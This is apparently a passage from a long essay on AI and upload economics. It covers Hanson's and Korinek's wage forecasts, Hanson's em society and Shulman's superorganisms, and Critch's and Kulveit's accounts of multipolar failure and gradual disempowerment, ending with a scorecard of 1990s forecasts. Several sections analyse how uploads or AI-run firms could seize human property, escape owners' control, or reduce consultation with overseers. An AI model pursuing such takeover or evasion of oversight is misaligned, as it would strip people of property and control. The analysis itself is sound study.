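Wages could keep rising if customers insist on human service. Hanson got this result in 1998 by reserving some jobs for people, and Korinek and Suh get it from what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. Even a small demand could be enough. If labour starts out earning 66% of income, output per head rises a hundredfold, and people then spend 1% of their income on work that only humans may do, average pay would be about one and a half times its original level. Restrepo is more doubtful, asking whether parents would really keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked a human touch. If enough customers accept a machine at some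 price, that price limits the human wage.

People can also earn high wages while their labour is the scarce complement to everything else, as in Korinek and Suh's model with a long tail of difficult tasks. But another scarce input can hold wages down. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation continues at its historical pace. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, although there are always some tasks that machines cannot do. The fixed resource limits how much capital is worth building, so investment eventually falls behind automation.

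Wages would fall later if machine labour grew slowly. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about $10^{21}$ operations a second and that of one brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. By those figures, existing computers could replicate only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to double another 16 to 23 times to match eight billion. Starting from Erdil and Besiroglu's upper estimate of 100 million human-equivalent workers, it would have to double only about six times. Governments could also slow automation deliberately. Korinek and Suh find that this can benefit workers considerably but would forgo a growing fraction of output.

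Delaying full automation is especially valuable to people who use the time to acquire capital. A worker who saved $5,000 a year at 6% would have about $184,000 after 20 years but only $16,000 after three. Korinek and Suh's values imply a 40% return on capital, after depreciation, in a fully automated economy. At that rate, $184,000 would yield about $74,000 a year, and $16,000 would yield about $6,400.

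## One dominant power or many competitors

People can live off capital only as long as nobody takes it from them, and that risk depends partly on who holds power once machine minds do most of the work. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Bostrom calls the opposite a singleton, a world in which one decision-making body can solve major coordination problems. That body could be a government, an AI or a group of copies. Hanson's wage forecast depends on a multipolar world, because a singleton could limit copying.

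### Why uploads might not revolt

Hanson asked in 1994 what would stop uploads from refusing to repay their loans and seizing everyone else's property. He compared this with children refusing to repay their student loans, and with short people killing all the tall people. He argued that many groups could take over by force if their members coordinated, but few try. Short people, for example, know that blond people might be killed next, and some of their best friends are tall.

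Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore thought the best way to keep the peace was for uploads to live and work among humans, and to lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought it might be a mistake to banish them to space or the seas, and a worse one to treat them as property. In a footnote he applied a similar argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

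Hanson also saw no clear military advantage in uploads. A soldier with a recent backup need not fear death, but Hanson regarded this as cheap labour applied to war, which does not determine whether attack is cheaper than defence or how fast an army can grow compared with the economy. He was more worried about a sudden transition, which was one reason he argued against delaying uploads.

His point about precedent can be written as a simple condition. Suppose humans own a share $h$ of the world's wealth and uploads own the rest. If uploads seize the humans' share, there is a chance $q$ that the seizures continue and uploads lose a fraction $s$ of everything. They can then expect to keep $1 - qs$ of the total, compared with $1 - h$ if they leave humans alone. Revolt does not pay if

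$$qs > h.$$

If humans own 10% of the world's wealth, uploads need to see more than a one-in-five chance of losing half their wealth to be deterred from taking it. If humans own 1%, a one-in-fifty chance is enough, so humans become safer as their share shrinks. But this treats uploads as a single group. A faction that owns 1% of the world's wealth would double its holdings by taking the humans' 1%, and only an expected loss of more than half would deter it. The safety of human property would therefore depend on other uploads being willing to stop the faction.

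The comparison with short people is also weak because short and tall people need each other's work, whereas uploads might eventually need nothing from humans except their capital. Different speeds would also make it hard for humans and uploads to stay integrated. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience a two-second wait for a human's answer as more than half an hour, so few of its best friends would be human.

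### The society in *The Age of Em*

Hanson expanded the 1994 essay into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. Most of its ems are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. The copies of one person form a clan. The clan advises its members and has a reason to police them, because it is legally liable for what they do. Ems often make "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. The population of billions or trillions lives in a few dense, hot cities, and the economy doubles every month or faster.

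In Hanson's scenario, clans, firms and cities compete under law and contracts, and no single power rules them all. He suggests weighting votes by speed, because equal votes would not work for minds that run at such different speeds.

In Hanson's scenario, humans have to retire almost at once. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that humans as a group would be rich and quickly get richer, and that ems would leave most of the Earth to them, at least for a while. He now had a better reason to expect ems to respect human property. Old ems also retire, live on savings and run slowly, so any rule that let fast workers rob slow owners would threaten the ems' own future. Retired ems would therefore have a direct interest in protecting humans, which is a more dependable motive than friendship.

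Even so, that protection would have to last a long time in the ems' subjective experience. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, but at a thousand times human speed this is one or two thousand years of em politics. Few human legal systems have protected the same owners for even five hundred years. If the chance of a general confiscation were 1% per subjective century, human property would have an 82% to 90% chance of surviving the era. At 10% per century, the chance would be 12% to 35%.

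### What the reviewers disputed

The risk analyst Seth Baum thought Hanson was too hopeful about humans' prospects. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017), he argued that ems would be so much smarter than people, and so keen on profit, that they would find ways to trick, threaten or entice humans out of their wealth. Humans would then die out or barely survive. Hanson, in *Baum on Age of Em*, called Baum's paper the first academic review of his book.

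Baum's objection is strongest when no one breaks the law. Courts can return stolen property, but they rarely undo a bad bargain an adult agreed to. Humans would be bargaining with minds that can do a month of thinking in each hour of negotiation. They could hire ems to advise them, but they would have to judge which advisers to trust.

Baum also thought the book failed to show that anyone should want this world. He cited Hanson's proposal to speed up the transition by subsidising the technology. In the MIT interview Hanson said he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it, which is hard to reconcile with proposing a subsidy.

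Bryan Caplan accepted the premise of brain emulation for the sake of argument, but wrote on Econlib that Hanson had not reasoned rigorously from it. He thought employers would copy the most robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves, in which case at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. He also wrote that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence needed to support the claim that the economy would double every month. The prediction of slavery matters most here because Hanson counted segregated slaves among the groups most likely to rebel. If Caplan is right about how owners would behave, the main condition of the 1994 case for peace would not hold.

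Hanson dismissed the idea of one AI quickly improving itself and taking over, writing that it looked like a "super-villain comic book plot". Scott Alexander objected in his *Book Review* (2016) that this was no stranger than most of civilisation passing from humans to ems within a year or two. Oddness is a poor reason to reject either forecast. Arguments about how far one project could pull ahead are better.

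Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* predicts that the book will become a classic, largely because it contains so much to dispute.

### Copies that share one purpose

Carl Shulman had already used Hanson's economics to argue for a very different balance of power. He presented the argument at an Oxford seminar in January 2010 (Oxford Martin School, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, 2010). Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) cites Hanson's upload essay, his two best-known growth papers and his model of space colonists. Shulman accepts that competition would push wages down to the cost of hardware, and asks which copies would win.

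Shulman's answer is a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. Such a group could use two methods that copies afraid of deletion would resist. It could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy before it tires. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for work that takes less than an hour. The group could also train millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest.

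Some people already hold views that would make them willing. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might give up their lives for a cause, as soldiers do, and would do so more readily if copies could carry on their projects.

The group, or superorganism, could test a copy's loyalties thoroughly, use it for a short time, and replace it with the same saved version before its values drifted. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let a superorganism outbid everyone else for computers. It could also limit its own copying without help from the courts, and so keep the profits from its improvements.

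Governments might try to ban such groups, but Shulman thought a country that allowed them could quickly outgrow the rest. If two economies start out equal and double every $T_1$ and $T_2$ years, the faster one's lead after $t$ years is

$$2^{\,t\,(1/T_1 - 1/T_2)}.$$

Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one doubles its output every four weeks and the other every five. After a year, the first country's output is six times as large. With doubling times of 12 and 15 years, close to today's, the same lead would take 156 years to build. At the faster rates, a policy difference that today's governments could correct over several generations would decide within months which country dominates. This assumes the rival neither copies the leader's methods nor shares in its growth through trade.

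Shulman's war example challenges Hanson's view that cheap soldiers change little. In the example, either of two powers can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies as it built new hardware. If its economy still doubled every two weeks after the war, its numbers would recover in about seven weeks. Hanson had left open whether attack is cheaper than defence. In Shulman's example, both sides have the same weapons, and deterrence fails because one side does not mind the casualties. But a superorganism that cared about its factories might still hold back, since retaliation would hit those too.

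### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that organisms and human organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones, so a brain is more unified than a family, and a firm more than a nation. Shared values are hard to maintain when different parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and they do not guarantee coordinated action. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of Shulman's gains more easily. An em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware, without being devoted to a larger group.

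Hanson also pointed out that relying on short-lived copies can waste what they learn. If a thousand copies each learn something useful in a different job, there may be no easy way to combine their knowledge in one mind. A group that keeps going back to the same saved version loses that knowledge, and a mind that averages many skills may be worse at every job than a specialist. He concluded that em organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason for them to cover the world.

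The argument about lost skills is his strongest, because the loss gets worse the faster the economy changes. His evidence from firms and nations is weaker, because those organisations consist of different people, and no one has ever run one staffed by a million copies of the same person.

By 2016 Hanson and Shulman were closer than this exchange suggests. Hanson's spurs accept being ended, and his clans are groups of copies that trust one another and act together in law. If a thousand clans make up a population of a trillion, each has about a billion members. A thousand clans could reach an agreement far more easily than a trillion individuals, and a single very successful clan would be a major power. Hanson's clans therefore make a singleton somewhat more likely than he allowed in his reply to Shulman.

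### Unity by agreement

Nick Bostrom took up both lines of argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the chapter on multipolar scenarios, he uses Hanson's wage argument to describe a world of cheap digital workers, then asks whether a world with many powers after the takeoff would stay divided. He considers three ways it might not: one power could gain a decisive lead from a later technology, groups of copies could grow because their members have few conflicts of interest, or the competitors could unite by treaty.

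The treaty route depends on whether the parties can verify compliance. Shulman had proposed that two nations that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism, send joint teams of inspectors. The inspectors would live inside a program whose code anyone can read, and each side's copies could raise the alarm independently. All their messages would be public and too short to contain hidden messages. After each inspection the teams would be restored to a saved version, so a country could show them its secrets without fearing that they would remember what they saw. More superorganisms could join the scheme until it governed the world.

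Human arms inspectors can't forget what they have seen, so this would let treaties do things they can't do now. It would still depend on the first inspectors being honest and the program being secure, and a hidden flaw in either could give control to anyone who knew about it.

Shulman noted that a government could use the same tools to assign one loyal copy to watch each resident, either to uphold a liberal constitution or to make tyranny permanent. He thought superorganisms would raise the risk of a singleton with bad values but lower the risk that unrestrained competition would eliminate what people care about in life. He suggested choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully, so that whatever they later built would keep more of humanity's values.

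Others, including Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on brain emulation, doubted that anyone would achieve such unity. *Embracing competitive developments* (Koene 2011) starts from competition and natural selection at every scale. In the published version of his argument, Koene called it unrealistic to count on the global cooperation that a single friendly superintelligence would require. He preferred to upload people's minds so that they could compete in a balance of many intelligences like the one that already exists among humans.

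A balance of power also needs someone to maintain it. A body strong enough to stop any group from taking over would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if it did nothing else.

### Competition that nobody controls

A multipolar world could also go badly without a revolt or a war. In his review of Hanson's book, Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies replace its customers. Each step is profitable, but the economy ends up growing without serving anyone. Alexander took the idea from the writer Nick Land, and saw Hanson's ems as an early stage of this process.

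Hanson's response, *Alexander on Age of Em*, mostly addressed whether hard-working ems would still lead valuable lives. He pointed out that rest, wandering attention and friendship help people work, so employers would not simply remove them. But he declined to offer long-term assurances.

Five years later, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) presented several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In one, companies automate their management because slower rivals lose business. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, until they need nothing from outside the group. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen slowly run out. Critch calls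 the pressure behind this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. He gives wars and economies as examples.

Readers asked why this would happen if each company's AI did what its owners wanted. Such an AI would notice if its shareholders were short of food and spend money to feed them. Competition explains why firms produce and save a great deal, but not why the proceeds would never reach the owners. Critch replied that every board would tell its AI to consult it less often, because consultation is slow, while wishing the other boards would stop doing the same. He also warned against treating a machine almost aligned with its owners as perfectly aligned, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

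That calculation applies only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them, and owners who are running out of water have a strong reason to correct them. The readers' objection seems right for owners who keep effective control. Critch's story also requires boards to give up so much control that they can't take it back. Both sides agreed that better bargaining between companies or countries would help. One critic thought the most obvious harms would come from insecure property or from war between blocs that saved at different rates, which is fairly close to Hanson's and Shulman's concerns.

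Critch seems to have reached the problem by a different route from Hanson. He points to Allan Dafoe's work on cooperative AI and to Alexander's idea of "Moloch", a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. Hanson may have influenced Critch indirectly, since Alexander says few writers have influenced him more than Hanson.

### Losing influence without losing a fight

"Gradual disempowerment" became the usual name for this concern in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental AI development could lead to an existential catastrophe, even without a breakthrough or hostile AI, because humans would slowly lose influence over the systems that society depends on. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed their participation. For example, a government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy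 and educated. That reason is much weaker if its revenue comes from automated companies.

Hanson argued in 1994 that peace rests on groups depending on each other. Kulveit and colleagues describe what might happen as that dependence disappears. They present their argument as a generalisation of work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in 2018 and by Brinkmann and colleagues in 2023, so its nearest sources are recent. They also worry about more than confiscation, because people could keep every share they own and still lose their influence over laws, markets and public debate.

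Later in 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* set out the scenario as a chain of events in which AI becomes capable and widespread, displaces people from paid jobs, and leaves them unable to afford the basics. The paper classes this as an unintended risk involving many agents, and recommends managing much of it downstream by making sure people's needs are met. The chain is close to Hanson's wage forecast but leaves out his condition about ownership. That condition would prevent the last step only if the law kept protecting what people owned.

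*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) critiques the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and asks what mechanisms would produce the decline they describe. It finds that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because people who are losing their incomes can still vote, strike and obstruct the building of data centres as long as they have some influence. A slow decline gives them more time to react than a sudden takeover would, although, as with Critch's boards, people might see a problem clearly and still fail to stop together.

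Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation. People are in the best position to negotiate these measures while companies and governments still need their work, taxes and consent. If people wait until machines supply nearly everything, they will have to rely on promises they can no longer enforce.

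## How the 1990s forecasts have fared

Some of the dates that Hanson and Vinge gave have passed, and others are close enough for early signs to be visible. But several of their forecasts depend on inventions that nobody has made yet, and those forecasts should not count for or against the two men.

### Scoring rules

A forecast counts as right or wrong only if its date has passed, or if the change it describes should already be under way. A forecast rate counts as right if the actual rate is within a tenth of it. If a forecast depends on something that has not happened, the verdict is "condition not met". A median date is one by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to happen. Missing it counts as wrong, but a single miss is weak evidence because the forecaster gave it even odds.

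Forecasts with very long windows are hard to prove wrong. A reader of Hanson's blog complained that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction, because most people would be dead before anyone could check it. Where a long-range forecast implies something about the years since 1998, that implication is also checked below.

World growth means growth after inflation, as estimated by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The yearly figures are in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The table starts with the forecasts that have failed and ends with those that nobody can judge yet.

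| Forecast | Made | Conditional? | Measure | Result to late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy grows 4.3% a year | Hanson, 1998 | on no machine workers | average growth, 2000–25 | about 3.5% | wrong, too high |
| Economy starts doubling every one to two years, median date about 2025 | Hanson, 1998 | no | growth of 41% to 100% a year | about 3% | wrong at the median |
| Industrial mode with a 6.3-year doubling time is largest from 2020 | Hanson, 2000 | no | growth rising past 5.5% | growth has slowed | wrong so far |
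| Computer prices halve every two years | Hanson, 1998 | no | computing per dollar | doubled about every two and a half years, 2006–21 | wrong, somewhat too fast |
| Uploads arrive before AI | Hanson, 1994 | no | which does human jobs first | AI does parts of many jobs, and there are no uploads | wrong, unless AI stalls |
| Cheap hardware matches the brain around 2025 | Hanson, 1998, citing Moravec | no | operations per second | matches low estimates of the brain's power | right on Moravec's estimate |
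| Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Vinge, 1993 | no | better than people at nearly everything | not before 2005, and not so far | not yet due |
| A much faster growth mode | Hanson, 1998 and 2000 | no | doubling in four years or less | no sign | not yet due (about 2048 or 2100) |
| Fast growth through rising saving | Hanson, 1998 | no | growth without limit | no sign | not yet due (about 2150) |
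| Wages fall once machines replace most labour | Hanson, 1994 and 1998 | on cheap uploads or AI able to do most jobs | pay | no general fall | condition not met |
| A gradual surge | More, 1998 | on human-level AI | growth above trend | below trend | condition not met |

### World growth

World output grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, according to the IMF (2026). It fell by 2.7% in 2020, rebounded by 6.7% in 2021 and grew by 3.3% to 3.8% in each of the next four years. Growth averaged about 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2025, a rate that doubles the economy in 20 years instead of Hanson's 16. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) has lower figures, including 2.9% for 2025, because the bank gives less weight to fast-growing poorer countries.

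Two of Hanson's inputs account for more than half of the gap. He assumed that population would grow by 1.5% a year and that computer prices would halve every two years, with ordinary computers supplying about 40% of technological progress. Population has grown by about 1.15% a year since 2000, and computer prices have fallen more slowly. With 1.15% growth and a halving time of two and a half years, his equation gives

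$$g = \frac{0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.0115 + 0.02 \times 0.277}{0.48} \approx 0.038.$$

The rest of the gap may come from a difference in measurement. De Long's historical series, which Hanson used in his history paper, includes an allowance of about 0.7% a year for better and more varied products. Adding the same allowance to the IMF's figures gives 4.2%, very close to the forecast. Nobody knows whether official statistics still miss quality improvements at that rate.

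Hanson's fitted curves did worse. In the version he preferred, growth is a weighted average of farming's rate, which is almost zero, and industry's rate of 11% a year. That version implied the weight on industry would rise from 45% in 2000 to just over 51% in 2026, raising growth from 5.0% to 5.7%. The table compares the curves with the record.

| Source | Growth in world product, 2000–25 |
|---|---|
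| Hanson's preferred fit, three modes joined by CES | 4.0 times |
| His plain sum of four modes | 3.3 times |
| A constant 4.3% a year | 3.1 times |
| IMF figures plus De Long's allowance for quality | 3.0 times |
| IMF figures | 2.5 times |

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson still expected the economy to approach a doubling time of about six years. Growth has slowed instead, and the IMF projects 3.1% for 2031, compared with about 5.8% under his preferred fit. The plain sum, which Hanson considered the inferior model, has been more accurate over these 26 years. This matters for his most dramatic forecast, doubling times of one to three weeks, because it came from the preferred fit.

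The investment essay also implied a forecast for the years since 1998. Hanson extrapolated a trend to project fast growth in roughly another century and a half. That trend would have raised the ratio of saving to private returns from 68% in 1995 to about 74% now, and growth from 3.4% to 4.6%. Growth has not followed this path, although the projected date for fast growth is still far off.

### The missing jump

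The median date of about 2025 has passed without any jump. The IMF forecasts global growth of 3.1% this year, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At that rate, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. Hanson warned that his projection had "large uncertainties", and a median date of 2025 implies an even chance that the jump would come later or never. The miss should therefore reduce confidence in the method only slightly.

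Ordinary growth statistics would also give very little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a jump in the 2040s, the new mode raises the growth rate by 6% in the first year anyone could notice it, and by less than 0.4% the year before. A 6% rise in a growth rate of 3.4% is 0.2 percentage points, the same amount by which the IMF revised its forecast for 2027 between April and October 2026, largely because of investment in AI. So a forecaster who looked only at world output could easily mistake the first year of a new growth mode for a routine revision.

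The first version of Hanson's forecast put the change within the next 50 years or so, which leaves until about 2048. The later versions allow until about 2100. These distant deadlines make the forecast harder to refute, but they are not evidence for it. Some of his sample dates, including 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published them in 2000, so they were evidence against the method from the start.

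### Computer prices and the power of a brain

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, studied graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years, compared with every two years in Hanson's model. Over 28 years, computing would become about 2,400 times cheaper at the rate Epoch found, compared with about 16,000 times cheaper at Hanson's rate. Even at the slower rate, growth in his model with machine workers would be extraordinary.

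Hardware prices may be the wrong measure, though. In Hanson's model, software counts as either computers or ordinary capital, depending on how fast its price falls, and he expected it to behave like ordinary capital. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given score with a language model had fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Much of that fall came from better software and smaller models. For this case, Hanson suggested letting people's advantage over machines shrink over time, which makes machines worth using sooner. But the cost of machine workers is probably falling more slowly than Epoch AI's estimates, because those measure the price of passing tests rather than doing jobs.

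Whether the forecast about brains was right depends on how much computing a brain does. Moravec estimated about $10^{14}$ operations a second. A graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly that many, so on his estimate the forecast was right almost to the year. On Restrepo's range of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$, matching a brain would take 10 to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at around $30,000 each.

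An upload would need a lot of fast memory as well as processing speed. In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumed for the sake of argument that a brain model would need $10^{15}$ instructions a second and $10^{15}$ bits of fast memory. One H100 does about $10^{15}$ simple operations a second but has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding $10^{15}$ bits, or 125 terabytes, would take about 1,600 H100s and cost nearly $50 million. Slower memory is much cheaper, but an upload that relied on it would think more slowly. A language model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fits in about two terabytes. If Hanson's memory figure is roughly right, a trained model can be far cheaper to run than an upload, which partly explains why AI could advance without brain-sized machines.

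### Uploads and AI

Researchers trying to read brains have made the most progress in mapping the connections between neurons. They mapped a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many.

If the number of neurons in the largest complete map kept doubling about every four years, as it did between these two maps, researchers would map a human brain shortly after 2100, though two maps are weak evidence of a trend. The map would still lack most of what Hanson asked for, because a wiring diagram does not record how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Modellers have had the worm's wiring diagram for four decades and have found it difficult to reproduce the animal's behaviour from it.

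Hanson compared two ways to get machine intelligence, writing an intelligent program and copying a brain, and guessed that copying would come first. Training a neural network turned out to be a third method. A company adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it predicts text well, then trains it further on tasks. The engineers need to understand the training process but not how the finished network thinks. Hanson was right that people might get machine intelligence without a theory of thought, but he expected them to do it by uploading brains.

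Hanson suggested in a footnote that computers in 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that did not deal much with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer. A language model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it writes. The fastest computer of 1994 did about 170 billion operations a second, so with enough memory it could have written about one a second. Training was the obstacle, because Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which would have taken the 1994 machine over a million years.

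No AI can do every human job yet, so uploads could still arrive first, but only if AI development stalled for a very long time.

### What trained models have in common with uploads

The 1994 essay describes an upload era that ends when AI becomes competitive. If AI comes first, that era may never begin. The first uploads would have to compete with widespread, capable AI, so people would have much less reason to fund uploading for profit, though they might still fund it to extend their lives or to study the brain.

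The economics of copying apply almost unchanged to trained models. If a company spends $1 billion training a model that does the work of a thousand people for a year, each of those jobs has to bring in $1 million to cover the training, but with a million jobs the figure falls to $1,000. AI companies therefore have the same reason as Hanson's upload families to charge well above the cost of running a copy. Competition between similar models then pushes the price down towards the cost of hardware. But a model loses much of its value when a better one comes out, so its owner may have only a year or so to recover the training cost.

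One step in the wage argument is simpler for AI than for uploads, because an owner does not have to negotiate a minimum income with a trained model. The owner makes another copy whenever a customer will pay more than the copy costs to run, so wages can fall without any change in the copies' values.

The arguments about borrowing, selection and whether a copy's life would be worth living still apply only to minds that own things and make their own choices. Most of Hanson's case for peace does not apply to AI either, because it relies on human motives that an AI might not share.

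A copy of a competent lawyer should do nearly everything the lawyer could do at a desk, including jobs she had never been tested on. The abilities of trained models are much less even. They may write a contract well and then make a mistake that no lawyer would make, so an employer has to find out task by task where they can replace people. Hanson's growth model with a continuum of jobs therefore seems a better guide to trained models than his forecast that uploads would make wages fall suddenly.

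An upload could also keep learning on the job from its colleagues, whereas a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed until its developer trains a new version. In the meantime, the model can use notes and documents. Once the new version is trained, the developer can give every user the improvement at once.

Hanson also briefly described the case in which AI comes first. He wrote that owning loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, and there would be hardly any point in working except for pleasure. But people who own nothing would have to compete with this cheap labour.

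### Wages and jobs so far

Hanson's wage forecasts apply once machines can do most jobs at a price that competes with human pay. That has not happened, and almost every economic theory predicts that wages will not collapse while people still do most of the work. The absence of a general fall in wages is therefore not evidence for or against his forecasts.

In the continuum model, an early sign would be wages falling relative to output per head. If machines went from doing 10% of jobs to 15%, wages would fall by nearly 6% on this measure, though they could still be rising in absolute terms.

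The evidence shows little effect on employment overall and possibly a larger one on some young workers. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had noticed no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) used Danish records for 11 exposed occupations and found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (first published in 2025) used American payroll data and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those occupations had held up. The change appeared much more in employment than in pay.

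The American result is consistent with AI replacing beginners' work and complementing experienced people's. In Hanson's terms, beginners would be close to the border between human and machine jobs. But companies were also cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen sharply. Both may have hurt new graduates in technology more than others. Even if AI explains the whole gap, a loss of entry-level jobs in some occupations is a much smaller change than machines setting the wage for everyone.

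### Vinge's window and More's surge

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005. AI systems already outperform people at many tasks, so whether he is judged right in 2030 may depend on what counts as superhuman. The summary of his essay made a bolder claim, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Nobody can say for certain whether that was wrong, because the means could exist before anyone had used them successfully.

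The test he proposed in 1998 had a clearer result, which favoured a singularity. He thought one was likely if the most powerful systems of the next ten or fifteen years were best described in biological terms. Neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain and trained rather than written line by line, began to overtake other methods of image recognition in 2012, just within his fifteen-year limit.

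Vinge's pessimistic law about diminishing returns to hardware looks partly right, because companies that train AI have often had to multiply their computing power to keep test results improving steadily. He expected such a law to lead to stagnation. It hasn't so far, because companies have kept multiplying their computing power, but it is unclear whether they can afford to continue.

More's surge has not appeared in world growth, which is below its 2000 to 2019 average. The IMF thinks spending on AI has helped to offset an energy shock from the war in the Middle East. In Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), the IMF says that whether this spending will speed up productivity growth "remains to be seen".

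The gains from AI spending are also concentrated in a few places. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, and the United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net AI-related imports last year. The number of economies that produce 95% of world growth fell from 54 to 32 in six months, partly because of the war. So far the boom is in building data centres and chips, whereas More's forecast was about what happens after machines with human-level ability start working.
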